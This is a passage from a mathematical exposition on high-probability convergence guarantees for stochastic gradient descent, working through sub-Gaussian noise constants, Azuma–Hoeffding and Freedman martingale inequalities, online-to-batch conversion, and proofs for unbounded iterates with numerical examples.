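SGD on a stored dataset can draw only finitely many gradients at a given point, so its noise there is bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian. However, Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026) argue in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* that boundedness alone doesn't determine how good a guarantee is, because its scale and constants also matter.

Suppose a problem has one parameter and a million examples, and one example's gradient is 1,000 larger than the gradient shared by all the others. Uniform sampling then gives noise of about 1,000 with probability one in a million and −0.001 otherwise. The standard deviation is about 1, but Hoeffding's lemma gives a sub-Gaussian constant of 500. The smallest possible constant is 190, from a formula for two-valued variables that *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) traces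 to Kearns and Saul in 1998. Under the norm version of the definition, the smallest constant is 264.

With σ = 264, R = G = 1, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the theorem of Liu and colleagues bounds the error by about 43. This is useless, since the starting point already has an error of at most GR = 1. The prescribed step size is about 0.0000046, so 10,000 steps would cover a distance of only 0.046 even if every true gradient had length 1 and pointed the right way. The bound on the mean error depends on the noise only through its variance and is still 0.014.

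A run of 10,000 steps draws the unusual example with probability just under 0.01, so at least 99% of runs have almost no noise. In the other runs, a single draw moves the parameter by about 7 at the step size of 0.0071 that suits the mean bound, even though the parameter started only 1 away from the optimum. The sub-Gaussian constant has to account for this rare event at every δ, including those for which the event doesn't matter. The constant is also hard to measure, because a sample of 10,000 gradients usually wouldn't include the one that determines it.

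Tong and colleagues use a family of heavier-tailed noise conditions with a parameter β, where a larger β means lighter tails. Noise of length at most M satisfies all of them. As β grows, the scale they assign to this noise falls from M towards 0.58M, but another constant in their convergence bound grows without limit. Describing the same noise as lighter-tailed can therefore make the guarantee worse.

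### Why the condition is conditional on the past

The Chernoff argument for sums used independence, but SGD's noise terms are not independent. The noise at step t depends on the point x_t, which depends on all the earlier draws. A condition on the distribution of each ξ_t, averaged over all possible pasts, would therefore be too weak.

For example, suppose that with probability 0.01 the first draw sends the run into a region where the noise is +10 or −10 with equal chance at every later step, and that otherwise there is no noise. Averaged over both cases, the noise at any one step has standard deviation 1 and sub-Gaussian constant 3.1. If we treated the steps as independent, the Chernoff method would bound the probability that the noise sums to more than 20√T by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true probability for large T is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, more than 300,000 times as large, because a run that enters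 the region has large noise at every later step.

The conditional version rules this out. After a bad first draw the noise has sub-Gaussian constant 10, so σ must be at least 10. The Chernoff method then gives a bound of 0.14, which is valid but loose.

Authors often assume, as Zhu and colleagues do, that the gradient noise at every point x has norm constant σ. This pointwise condition implies the conditional one if the next sample is independent of the past, because x_t is fixed given the past.

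### One noise scale for every parameter value

In its pointwise form, the assumption requires the same σ to work at every point the run could reach, which may be the whole space in an unconstrained problem.

Even least squares violates the assumption that gradient noise is sub-Gaussian with the same σ at every point. Let each example have an input z and the loss (zx − zx*)²/2, where z² is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The objective is then f(x) = (x − x*)²/2, and the gradient noise at x is ±(x − x*). This noise is bounded at each x, but its magnitude equals the distance to the optimum, so no single σ works for all x. If z is instead a standard Gaussian variable, the noise is (z² − 1)(x − x*), which is not sub-Gaussian at any point except the optimum.

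If x is confined to a domain of diameter D, the first example satisfies the sub-Gaussian assumption with σ = D. The bound then depends on D through σ, even in a theorem that otherwise depends only on R. Tong and colleagues make the related point that assuming a single limit on the noise for all datasets and all iterates is stronger than assuming the noise is bounded at each iterate.

Many expectation bounds also assume that the same variance bound holds at every point, but weaker assumptions can replace this one. One lets the variance grow with the gradient, up to σ²(1 + ‖∇f(x)‖²), and the first least-squares example satisfies it with σ = 1. Madden and colleagues report that this condition is enough to prove SGD converges with probability one on smooth non-convex objectives. They wrote in 2021 that it was not clear how to get a high-probability rate from it.

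## How do martingale inequalities bound the noise in one run?

For convex f, the expectation bound and the high-probability bound both come from one inequality that holds on every run and contains two sums that depend on the noise. One sum has mean zero, so it vanishes when we average over runs, and the variance bounds the average of the other. In a single run both sums remain, and we need a martingale inequality to show that the mean-zero sum is small with high probability.

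### An inequality that holds on every run

Suppose that f is convex and G-Lipschitz on a convex domain of diameter D that contains the minimiser x*. If SGD has to move a point back into the domain, that move never takes it further from x*, because the domain is convex. Expanding the square of ‖x_t − ηĝ_t − x*‖ therefore gives

‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_t − x*‖² − 2η⟨ĝ_t, x_t − x*⟩ + η²‖ĝ_t‖²

Replace ĝ_t by ∇f(x_t) + ξ_t in the inner product. Convexity gives ⟨∇f(x_t), x_t − x*⟩ ≥ f(x_t) − f(x*), so after rearranging

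f(x_t) − f(x*) ≤ (‖x_t − x*‖² − ‖x_{t+1} − x*‖²)/(2η) + ⟨ξ_t, x* − x_t⟩ + (η/2)‖ĝ_t‖²

When we add this up over all T steps, each squared distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the one at the start and the one at the end. What remains is at most R²/(2η), and R is at most D. The squared length ‖ĝ_t‖² is at most 2G² + 2‖ξ_t‖². Dividing by T, and using the fact that f at the plain average x̄ is at most the average of f along the path, we get

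f(x̄) − f(x*) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG² + (1/T) Σ ⟨ξ_t, x* − x_t⟩ + (η/T) Σ ‖ξ_t‖²

The derivation so far uses no probability, so the inequality would hold even if an adversary chose the noise vectors. All the randomness in the bound comes from the inner-product sum, Σ_t ⟨ξ_t, x* − x_t⟩, and the squared-noise sum, Σ_t ‖ξ_t‖².

### Averaging over runs

Fix everything that happened before step t. SGD computed x_t from the earlier draws alone, so x_t is now a known vector, while ξ_t is still random with mean zero. Hence

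E[⟨ξ_t, x* − x_t⟩ | past] = ⟨E[ξ_t | past], x* − x_t⟩ = 0

This holds for every past, so it also holds on average over all pasts, and the inner-product sum has mean zero. The argument would fail with x_{t+1} in place of x_t, because x_{t+1} already contains −ηξ_t. Without the projection, the mean of ⟨ξ_t, x* − x_{t+1}⟩ would be ηE‖ξ_t‖², which is positive.

We need only a variance bound to control the squared-noise sum in expectation. If E‖ξ_t‖² is at most σ², then the mean error is at most D²/(2ηT) + η(G² + σ²). Taking the expectation of ‖ĝ_t‖² before splitting it halves the second term. The cross term 2⟨∇f(x_t), ξ_t⟩ also has mean zero, so E‖ĝ_t‖² is at most G² + σ² rather than 2(G² + σ²). This gives the standard expectation bound that Attia and Koren restate.

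### What remains in one run

Suppose that the noise is bounded, with ‖ξ_t‖ ≤ σ at every step. The sum of the squared noise is then at most Tσ² on every run, so it contributes at most ησ² to the error, the same bound that held on average.

The inner-product sum is harder to bound because no factor of η multiplies it. A single term can be as large as σD, and if every term equalled σD, the average would too. With D = G = σ = 1, this average is 1, the largest error a G-Lipschitz function can have on the domain. A useful bound for one run therefore depends on positive and negative terms mostly cancelling.

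Let Z_t = ⟨ξ_t, x* − x_t⟩ and S_t = Z_1 + … + Z_t, and let H_t be the information in the first t draws. The sequence H_0, H_1, H_2, … is a filtration, meaning that each H_t includes all the information in H_{t−1}. We can compute x_t from H_{t−1}, but we need H_t to know ξ_t. The calculation above shows that E[Z_t | H_{t−1}] = 0 for every t, so Z_1, Z_2, … is a martingale difference sequence. S_t is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, is its present value.

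A martingale behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Here the stake is the vector x* − x_t, which may depend on all the earlier outcomes, and the next outcome is ξ_t, so no rule for setting the stakes can change the expected winnings.

The minimiser x* also has to be fixed in advance. This is true when f is the average loss over the source of the data, or over a stored dataset from which SGD draws at random with replacement. It can fail if x* minimises the loss on the same sample that a single pass consumes, because x* then depends on future draws. Zhang, Zhang and Mo (2026) face this problem in *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, where the loss function changes at every step, and they assume that an opponent picks all the loss functions before the first step.

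### Why the terms are not independent

Like the noise vectors themselves, the Z_t depend on earlier draws through x_t. For example, take f(x) = x²/2 on the interval from −1 to 1, with x* = 0, x_1 = 0 and η = 0.5, and let ξ_t be +1 or −1 by a fair coin. Then x_2 = −0.5ξ_1 and x_3 = −0.25ξ_1 − 0.5ξ_2, so

Z_2 = 0.5 ξ_1ξ_2 and Z_3 = ξ_3 (0.25ξ_1 + 0.5ξ_2)

If the first two coins agree, Z_2 is +0.5 and Z_3 is ±0.75. If they differ, Z_2 is −0.5 and Z_3 is ±0.25, so Z_3 is larger in magnitude when Z_2 is positive.

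If Z_2 and Z_3 were independent, the mean of exp(Z_2 + Z_3) would equal the product of the means of exp(Z_2) and exp(Z_3), which is 1.31 here. The true mean is 1.38, so the product rule that the Chernoff method uses for independent sums underestimates it.

The Z_t may be dependent, but they are still uncorrelated. For s < t, Z_s is known by the time of step t and Z_t has mean zero given the past, so E[Z_s Z_t] = 0. The variance of S_T is therefore the sum of the variances of the Z_t, which is at most Tσ²D², and Chebyshev's inequality bounds S_T/T by σD/√(δT) with probability at least 1 − δ. With σ = D = 1 and T = 10⁶, this bound is 0.01 for δ = 0.01 but 1 for δ = 10⁻⁶. To get a better bound for small δ, we need to use exponential moments.

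### Azuma–Hoeffding, one step at a time

Let c = σD, so that Z_t always lies between −c and c. Once we fix the past, Z_t is an ordinary random variable with mean zero in this interval. Hoeffding's lemma then gives, for every real λ,

E[exp(λZ_t) | H_{t−1}] ≤ exp(λ²c²/2)

The right-hand side is the same for every past, and this replaces independence. Define

M_t = exp(λS_t − tλ²c²/2), with M_0 = 1

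Going from M_{t−1} to M_t multiplies it by exp(λZ_t − λ²c²/2). Given the past, M_{t−1} is a known number, and the mean of the multiplier is at most 1. Therefore

E[M_t | H_{t−1}] ≤ M_{t−1}

A process with this property is called a supermartingale, meaning that, given the past, its expected next value never exceeds its present one. Averaging over all the draws gives E[M_t] ≤ E[M_{t−1}] for each t from 1 to T, so E[M_T] ≤ M_0 = 1.

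The Chernoff method now works as it did for independent sums. It bounds the probability that S_T ≥ u by exp(Tλ²c²/2 − λu) for every λ > 0, and the best choice, λ = u/(Tc²), gives the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality:

P(S_T ≥ u) ≤ exp(−u²/(2Tc²))

Equivalently, S_T is at most c√(2T log(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for independent terms, so the dependence between steps does not weaken it. Hoeffding remarked in 1963 that his proof extended to martingales, and Azuma published the martingale version in 1967.

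### The theorem on a bounded domain

Putting c = σD into the inequality for every run gives a complete high-probability theorem. If f is convex and G-Lipschitz on a domain of diameter D and the noise never exceeds σ in length, then with probability at least 1 − δ

f(x̄) − f(x*) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + η(G² + σ²) + σD √(2 log(1/δ)/T)

The best constant step size is η = D/√(2(G² + σ²)T), which makes the part of the bound without δ equal to D√(2(G² + σ²)/T). Zhang (2025), in *High Probability Analysis for SGD*, gives the same proof and compares the result with the bound on the mean and the worst case. The table makes the same comparison for D = G = σ = 1 and T = 10⁶, where η = D/(2√T) = 0.0005.

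| Contribution to the bound | Mean over runs | One run, with probability 0.99 | Worst possible run |
|---|---|---|---|
| D²/(2ηT) + ηG² | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Squared-noise sum | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Inner-product sum | 0 | 0.0030 | 1 |
| Total | 0.0020 | 0.0050 | 1.002 |

The sharper treatment of ‖ĝ_t‖² would reduce the total for the mean to 0.0015. Only the inner-product row changes between the mean and a single run.

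Applying Markov's inequality to the mean of 0.002 gives much weaker limits, as the next table shows.

| δ | Inner-product term | Whole bound for one run | Markov's inequality applied to 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0021 | 0.0041 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0053 | 0.0073 | 2,000 |

The limit of 2,000 is useless because the error can't exceed GD = 1. At δ = 0.01, the bound from Markov's inequality would need about 1,600 times as many steps to reach the martingale argument's limit of 0.0050. The inner-product term is the larger part of the bound whenever δ is below about 0.135, so at the usual values of δ most of the bound comes from requiring high confidence.

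The step size doesn't appear in the inner-product term and doesn't depend on δ, so the bound holds for every δ with the same tuning, unlike in the theorem of Liu and colleagues. Converting the high-probability bound back to a bound on the mean now requires no extra condition. It gives a mean error of at most about 0.0033, roughly twice what the direct proof gives.

### Freedman's inequality

Azuma–Hoeffding uses only the largest value that a term could take. If large values are rare, this is wasteful. Freedman's inequality replaces the worst case by the accumulated conditional variance

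V_T = Σ E[Z_t² | H_{t−1}]

It still needs a limit c on |Z_t|. In the form that Parletta, Paudice and colleagues (2022), in *High Probability Bounds for Stochastic Subgradient Schemes with Heavy Tailed Noise*, state, it reads

P(S_T > u and V_T ≤ v) ≤ exp( −u² / (2(v + cu/3)) )

The proof again builds an exponential supermartingale, with a variance in place of the worst case. The ratio (e^x − 1 − x)/x² increases with x, so for λ > 0 and Z_t ≤ c

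exp(λZ_t) ≤ 1 + λZ_t + ψ Z_t², where ψ = (e^{λc} − 1 − λc)/c²

Taking the mean given the past removes the term λZ_t, and the rest is at most exp(ψ E[Z_t² | H_{t−1}]). The process exp(λS_t − ψV_t) is therefore a supermartingale. If S_T exceeds u and V_T is below v, the process exceeds exp(λu − ψv) at time T. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of this event, and choosing λ = u/(v + cu/3) gives the formula.

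If V_T never exceeds v, we can solve for u. With probability at least 1 − δ,

S_T ≤ √(2v log(1/δ)) + (2c/3) log(1/δ)

The Azuma–Hoeffding bound has Tc² in place of v and lacks the last term of Freedman's bound. Because that term doesn't grow with T, Freedman's inequality is sharper over long runs unless the standard deviation of the summands is almost equal to their largest value (within about 0.1% for T = 10⁶ and δ = 0.01).

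For example, suppose D = G = 1 and T = 10⁶ as before, but the noise has variance at most 1 and length up to M = 10. Azuma–Hoeffding now has to use c = 10, and even with a retuned step size the theorem gives a bound of about 0.045 at δ = 0.01. Freedman's inequality gives about 0.0053, close to the 0.0050 for noise whose length never exceeds 1.

To get this, we apply the inequality twice, with δ/2 each time, once to the inner-product sum and once to the squared-noise sum, whose worst case has also grown by a factor of 100. The differences ‖ξ_t‖² − E[‖ξ_t‖² | H_{t−1}] form a martingale difference sequence with absolute values at most M² and conditional variance at most M²σ². The inequality then bounds their average over the run by 0.033, so the squared-noise sum behaves almost as it does in expectation.

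Martingale inequalities give loose bounds on the dataset of the previous section, in which one example in a million has a gradient 1,000 larger than the rest. On a domain of diameter 1 with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, Azuma–Hoeffding bounds the average of the Z_t by about 30. Freedman's inequality gives 0.31, about a hundred times smaller, and nearly all of that comes from the term with c. Even this bound is much too large, since at least 99% of runs never sample the unusual example.

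Tropp (2011), in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, describes Freedman's inequality as the martingale counterpart of Bernstein's inequality for independent sums and extends it to matrices. *Adaptivity of averaged stochastic gradient descent to local strong convexity* (2013) uses a version that bounds the largest of S_1, …, S_T, with an extra factor of 2 in front of the exponential. This version is useful when a proof must control the whole path and not only S_T.

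### When the variance shrinks along the way

The conditional variance of Z_t is at most σ²‖x_t − x*‖², which falls as the run approaches x*. For strongly convex f this improves the rate. Let A be the sum of f(x_t) − f(x*) over the run. Strong convexity bounds ‖x_t − x*‖² by (2/μ)(f(x_t) − f(x*)), so V_T is at most (2σ²/μ)A. The error controls the variance, and through Freedman's inequality the variance controls the error. If a is the part of the bound on A that doesn't involve the inner-product sum, we get roughly

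A ≤ a + √(4σ²A log(1/δ)/μ) + (2σD/3) log(1/δ)

Since √(yA) ≤ A/2 + y/2 for any y ≥ 0, this rearranges to

A ≤ 2a + (4σ²/μ) log(1/δ) + (4σD/3) log(1/δ)

With step size 1/(μt), a is of order (G² + σ²) log(T)/μ. The average error A/T is then of order (log T + log(1/δ))/T, whereas the general convex theorem gives order 1/√T.

Freedman's inequality needs a limit v on the accumulated variance that is chosen in advance, but here the limit depends on the random quantity A. One remedy is to apply the inequality to a grid of limits, each twice the one before, and combine the results with a union bound, which multiplies the failure probability by a factor of order log T. *Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent* calls the circular dependence between the limit and the martingale a "chicken and egg" phenomenon and proves a generalised Freedman inequality that allows it.

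A simulation by Zhang, Zhang and Mo is consistent with this. They ran SGD with step size 1/t on strongly convex quadratic losses in five dimensions, adding Gaussian noise, and repeated each configuration 10,000 times. Regret is the total loss along the path minus the total loss of the best fixed point. Its 95th percentile grew like log T, although their theorem for this setting contains a term that grows like √T. That term probably appears because their proof replaces ‖x_t − x*‖ with the diameter D at every step, while the actual distance shrinks.

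### Online-to-batch conversion

The martingale argument comes from online learning and was later applied to SGD with noisy gradients. In online learning, an algorithm chooses a point x_t, then sees an example z_t and incurs the loss ℓ(x_t, z_t). Many online algorithms have regret bounds that hold for every sequence of examples. Online-to-batch conversion runs such an algorithm on independent examples from the same distribution and returns the average point x̄, which turns the regret bound into a guarantee on new data.

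The step that makes this work is the one that we used for SGD. The point x_t depends only on earlier examples, so ℓ(x_t, z_t) − f(x_t) has mean zero given the past. For losses between 0 and 1 these differences are bounded, and Azuma–Hoeffding applies. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) traces the conversion from Littlestone in 1989 to the 2004 theorem of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, which says that with probability at least 1 − δ

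f(x̄) ≤ (1/T) Σ ℓ(x_t, z_t) + √(2 log(1/δ)/T)

The user can compute the sum on the right during the run by recording the loss on each new example just before the algorithm learns from it. For a million examples and δ = 0.01, the average loss on new data is at most this recorded average plus 0.003. The guarantee holds only for the first pass, because on a second pass x_t already depends on z_t and the differences no longer have mean zero.

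Kakade's *Online to Batch Conversions* compares x̄ with the best point, x*, by subtracting the same difference for x*. The terms can then be as large as 2 in absolute value, which doubles the confidence term to 0.006. The rest of the bound is the regret divided by T. The inequality at the start of this argument, which holds for every run, is such a regret bound, with the linear function ⟨ĝ_t, x⟩ as the loss at step t. The martingale then relates these noisy linear losses to f.

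Later work mostly tries to replace the √(log(1/δ)/T) term with something smaller, using Freedman's inequality. A random loss between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so an algorithm with a small average loss also has small fluctuations. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) uses this fact to get faster rates. Kakade and Tewari got faster rates in 2008 for strongly convex losses, where the variance of the loss difference shrinks with the error, and Mehta extended their argument to exp-concave losses. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) notes that without such a property the variance term is of order 1/√T in the worst case, and cancels that term against a negative term in the regret bound.

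The same argument covers accelerated methods, which evaluate gradients at averaged points. *Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality* (2025) checks that the averaged point depends only on information from earlier steps, so the gradient noise at that point still forms a martingale difference sequence.

### Sub-Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so neither Azuma–Hoeffding nor Freedman's inequality applies to it directly. Considering only the runs in which the noise never exceeds some high threshold would bound it, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this can destroy the martingale property. For instance, in the dataset with one unusual example, the runs that never draw that example have noise of −0.001 at every step, so the mean is no longer zero.

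The exponential supermartingale needs no such shortcut. Its construction used the largest value of Z_t only to bound E[exp(λZ_t) | H_{t−1}], and a sub-Gaussian assumption supplies that bound directly. Under the directional version with constant s, the noise along the vector x* − x_t satisfies

E[exp(λZ_t) | H_{t−1}] ≤ exp(λ²s²‖x* − x_t‖²/2) ≤ exp(λ²s²D²/2)

The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the inner-product term becomes sD√(2 log(1/δ)/T).

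The norm version takes one more step, given in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming* (Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues, 2009). Since |Z_t| ≤ D‖ξ_t‖, the assumption gives E[exp(Z_t²/c²) | H_{t−1}] ≤ e with c = σD. We want to bound the mean of exp(λZ_t) for λ > 0.

- If λc ≤ 1, use e^x ≤ x + exp(x²) with x = λZ_t. The linear part has mean zero. The remaining part, exp(λ²Z_t²), is exp(Z_t²/c²) raised to the power λ²c² ≤ 1, so by Jensen's inequality its mean is at most exp(λ²c²).
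- If λc > 1, use λZ_t ≤ λ²c²/2 + Z_t²/(2c²). The mean of exp(λZ_t) is then at most exp(λ²c²/2 + 1/2), which is below exp(λ²c²).

Either way the exponent is λ²c², twice the exponent for bounded noise, so the inner-product term grows by a factor of √2. Parletta and colleagues use a sharper lemma that reduces this factor to √(3/2), about 1.22.

The squared-noise sum also loses its fixed limit. Taking one conditional expectation at a time works here too. Each factor exp(‖ξ_t‖²/σ²) has mean at most e given the past, so the exponential of the whole sum, divided by σ², has mean at most e^T. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

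Σ ‖ξ_t‖² ≤ σ²(T + log(1/δ))

For a million steps the logarithm is negligible. Giving each of the two sums a failure probability of δ/2, we get, with probability at least 1 − δ,

f(x̄) − f(x*) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG² + ησ²(1 + log(2/δ)/T) + σD √(3 log(2/δ)/T)

In the running example this is 0.0060 at δ = 0.01 and 0.0086 at δ = 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.0050 and 0.0073 for bounded noise.

Nemirovski and colleagues gave an early high-probability analysis of this kind in 2009. They wanted to show that SGD-type methods could compete with the main alternative of the time, which draws a sample once and then minimises the average loss on it. The theoretical sample size for that alternative includes a term proportional to the dimension d, while theirs has no such term in the Euclidean case. They assumed that the whole stochastic gradient satisfies E[exp(‖ĝ_t‖²/M²)] ≤ e. For a constant step size, their error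 bound grows like log(1/δ) rather than its square root, so the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows like log²(1/δ).

The extra factor comes from bounding the squared-noise sum with a convexity argument. The argument holds for any dependence between the steps, but it multiplies the full sum by 1 + log(1/δ) instead of adding a single logarithm to T. On a ball of diameter 1, with stochastic gradients of norm at most 2 and T = 10⁶, the resulting bound is 0.023 at δ = 0.01 and 0.041 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

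Parletta and colleagues also prove a version for users who don't know T in advance. The step size is γ/√t at step t, and the bound holds at whatever step the user stops, although γ depends on δ. With the same values of D, G and σ, the bound gives 0.0070 and 0.0099 after a million steps.

All these bounds use D to limit ‖x* − x_t‖ before the noise at step t arrives. Without a bounded domain, how large that distance can become depends on the earlier noise, so the constant c can't be fixed at the start.

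## How does the proof work when the iterates have no bound in advance?

Without a bounded domain, the martingale proof becomes circular. The size of each term ⟨ξ_t, x* − x_t⟩ depends on the distance ‖x_t − x*‖, which depends on the earlier noise, and the proof has to bound the effect of that noise. For non-convex f, the martingale terms are ⟨∇f(x_t), ξ_t⟩, and the gradient norm takes the place of the distance.

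### What the circularity costs

A worst-case bound on the distance is easy to find but too large to be useful. If the noise never exceeds σ, one step moves the point by at most η(G + σ). With R = G = σ = 1, T = 10⁶ and η = 0.0005, the run could end as far as 1,001 from x*. Putting D = 1,001 into the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives an inner-product term of about 3.0 at δ = 0.01, which is larger than the starting point's error of at most 1. A longer run doesn't help, because the worst-case distance grows like √T and the inequality shrinks the term only by a factor of 1/√T.

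Liu and colleagues explain that earlier high-probability proofs therefore assumed a bounded domain, bounded gradients or both. Either assumption rules out f(x) = x²/2 on the whole line. A bounded domain also makes the guarantee depend on D, even though the starting point may be much closer to the optimum. With D = 100, R = 1, T = 10⁶ and δ = 0.01, the inner-product term alone is 0.30, while the theorem of Liu and colleagues, which depends only on R, bounds the whole error by 0.018. In the non-convex case, Madden and colleagues considered projecting the iterates onto a bounded set but decided against it because projection causes other difficulties.

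Expectation bounds don't require a bound on the iterates in advance when G and σ are fixed, because ⟨ξ_t, x* − x_t⟩ has mean zero however far x_t is from x*. Distance becomes a problem when the stochastic gradients may grow with it. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (2026) treats such a case and first has to show that the iterates stay bounded on average. It uses step sizes inversely proportional to the growth constant, which keep this bound from growing with T.

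### Following a run until it strays

One way to handle this is to analyse the run only while the iterates stay near x*. Suppose f is convex and G-Lipschitz on the whole space and the noise has norm at most σ. Let E_t be the event that the points x_1, …, x_t all lie within 2R of x*, and replace Z_t = ⟨ξ_t, x* − x_t⟩ by zero whenever E_t fails. E_t depends only on draws before step t, so the modified terms still have mean zero given the past. Each is also at most 2σR in absolute value.

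The Azuma–Hoeffding bound also holds for the largest partial sum. To prove this, we freeze the exponential supermartingale at the first step where the sum crosses the threshold and apply Markov's inequality to the frozen process. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every partial sum of the modified terms is at most 2σR√(2T log(1/δ)).

Now we can go through the run one step at a time. As long as E_t holds, the modified terms equal the original ones, and adding up the basic inequality gives

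‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ R² + 4ησR√(2T log(1/δ)) + 2η²T(G² + σ²)

If η is small enough for the right-hand side to be at most 4R², then x_{t+1} is also within 2R of x*, so E_{t+1} holds. Since E_1 holds trivially, every iterate stays within 2R of x* by induction. For R = G = σ = 1, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, a step size of 0.0022 is small enough, and the error of the average point is at most about 0.088.

*High-Probability Bounds for SGD under the Polyak-Lojasiewicz Condition with Markovian Noise* (2026) calls this kind of argument probabilistic induction and applies it where successive samples depend on one another. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires ‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f(x*)) at every x, which holds for strongly convex functions and some non-convex ones. The good event is that the suboptimality f(x) − f(x*) has stayed small so far. On this event the gradient and the noise are bounded, and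 a concentration inequality shows that the suboptimality probably stays small at the next step.

The method treats every step as if the run were at the edge of the allowed region, so it doesn't account for the noise terms usually shrinking as the run approaches x*. Proofs that apply a concentration inequality separately at each step also need a union bound over the T steps, which loosens the result.

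### A variance that depends on the martingale

*Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent* contains an inequality designed for the circular case. Harvey and colleagues restate it more simply, using the following quantities.

- d_1, …, d_T is a martingale difference sequence with sum S_T.
- v_t is a variance for step t, known before that step, such that E[exp(λd_t) | past] ≤ exp(λ²v_t/2) for every λ > 0. The total is V_T = v_1 + … + v_T.
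- β ≥ 0 is the part of the total variance that we can fix in advance.
- α_t ≥ 0 measures how much the noise at step t adds to the total variance, and α is the largest of the α_t.

Unlike Freedman's original inequality, the generalised version allows a limit on V_T that contains the martingale's own terms. If V_T ≤ Σ α_t d_t + β on every run, then for every x > 0

P(S_T ≥ x) ≤ exp( −x² / (4αx + 8β) )

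The proof is short. Take λ > 0 with 2αλ ≤ 1. By assumption Σ α_t d_t + β − V_T is never negative, so adding 2λ² times this quantity to λS_T can only make it larger:

λS_T ≤ Σ (λ + 2λ²α_t) d_t − 2λ²V_T + 2λ²β

The coefficient of d_t is at most 2λ, so the exponential of that term has mean at most exp(2λ²v_t) given the past. The matching part of −2λ²V_T cancels this factor. Repeating this one step at a time gives E[exp(λS_T)] ≤ exp(2λ²β). Markov's inequality with λ = x/(2αx + 4β) then yields the formula.

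Solving for x shows what the circularity costs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

S_T ≤ √(8β log(1/δ)) + 4α log(1/δ)

If the variance never exceeded β, Azuma–Hoeffding's argument would give √(2β log(1/δ)). The generalised inequality doubles this and adds a term proportional to α.

### Strongly convex objectives

The previous section bounded the total suboptimality A of a strongly convex run by a + S_T, where a doesn't involve the inner-product sum. With noise of length at most σ, the variances satisfy V_T ≤ (2σ²/μ)A, so

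V_T ≤ (2σ²/μ)(a + S_T)

This is the required form, with α = 2σ²/μ and β = 2σ²a/μ. The inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

A ≤ 2a + (12σ²/μ) log(1/δ)

Unlike the earlier derivation, this one needs no grid of variance limits and has no term with D. For μ = G = σ = 1, T = 10⁶ and δ = 0.01, the average error along the path is at most about 0.0001.

Harvey and colleagues apply the inequality to an average that weights the iterate x_t in proportion to t, with step size 2/(μ(t+1)) and noise of length at most 1. In their proof d_t = t⟨ξ_t, x* − x_t⟩, so V_T is the sum of t²‖x_t − x*‖². On every run, the squared distance at each step is at most a weighted sum of the earlier noise terms plus a non-random quantity. Summing these bounds with weights t² gives α of order T/μ and β of order G²T²/μ². For fixed G and μ, the inequality then bounds S_T by order T log(1/δ). Dividing by the sum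 of the weights, T(T+1)/2, gives an error of order log(1/δ)/T.

For the last iterate, *Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent* applies the same idea to a martingale S_t built from the distances ‖x_t − x_j‖ between each iterate and earlier ones. Its total variance V_t is at most αS_t + β, with α of order log(T)/T and β of order log²(T) log(1/δ)/T². Both terms in the resulting bound are of order log(T) log(1/δ)/T. Here the limit on the variance itself holds only with high probability, so the proof uses a version of the inequality that bounds the chance that S_t is large while V_t stays within its limit.

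Tong and colleagues use a similar argument in their 2026 proof for heavier-tailed noise. With high probability, the noise sum is at most a constant times log(4/δ) plus one tenth of another sum along the path. The rest of the proof can absorb this second term.

### When the distance contracts

For strongly convex objectives there is also a way to bound the distance itself. Suppose that a non-negative random quantity X_t satisfies

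X_{t+1} ≤ aX_t + bζ_t√X_t + c

where a < 1, b and c are non-negative, and ζ_t has mean zero given the past and lies between −1 and 1. *Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent* shows that X_t then exceeds K log(1/δ) with probability at most eδ, where K is the larger of 2c/(1 − a) and 2b²/(1 − a).

Here is the argument when X_1 ≤ K. By Hoeffding's lemma, the mean of exp(bζ_t√X_t/K) given the past is at most exp(b²X_t/(2K²)). The square root has disappeared, and the exponent is a small multiple of X_t/K. By the choice of K,

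E[exp(X_{t+1}/K) | past] ≤ exp( (1 − a)/2 + ((1 + a)/2) · X_t/K )

If exp(X_t/K) has mean at most e, Jensen's inequality shows that exp(X_{t+1}/K) does too. Markov's inequality completes the proof.

One example is the quadratic f(x) = (μ/2)‖x − x*‖² on the whole space, with noise ξ_t of length at most σ and a constant step size η ≤ 1/μ. Each step multiplies x_t − x* by 1 − ημ and then subtracts ηξ_t, so the squared distance satisfies the recursion with a = (1 − ημ)², b = 2η(1 − ημ)σ and c = η²σ², and K is at most 4ησ²/μ. For μ = σ = 1 and η = 0.01, if the run starts within 0.2 of x*, the squared distance at any chosen step is at most 0.22 with probability 0.99. If the run starts further away, the extra distance first shrinks at a geometric rate.

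Without strong convexity, nothing pulls the iterates back at a fixed rate, and this argument fails.

### Subtracting the distance inside the exponential

Liu and colleagues solve the problem for general convex functions by building the distance into the exponential supermartingale. Their result covers stochastic mirror descent, which generalises SGD by measuring progress with a Bregman divergence. For a function ψ that is 1-strongly convex, the divergence is

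D_ψ(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ⟨∇ψ(y), x − y⟩

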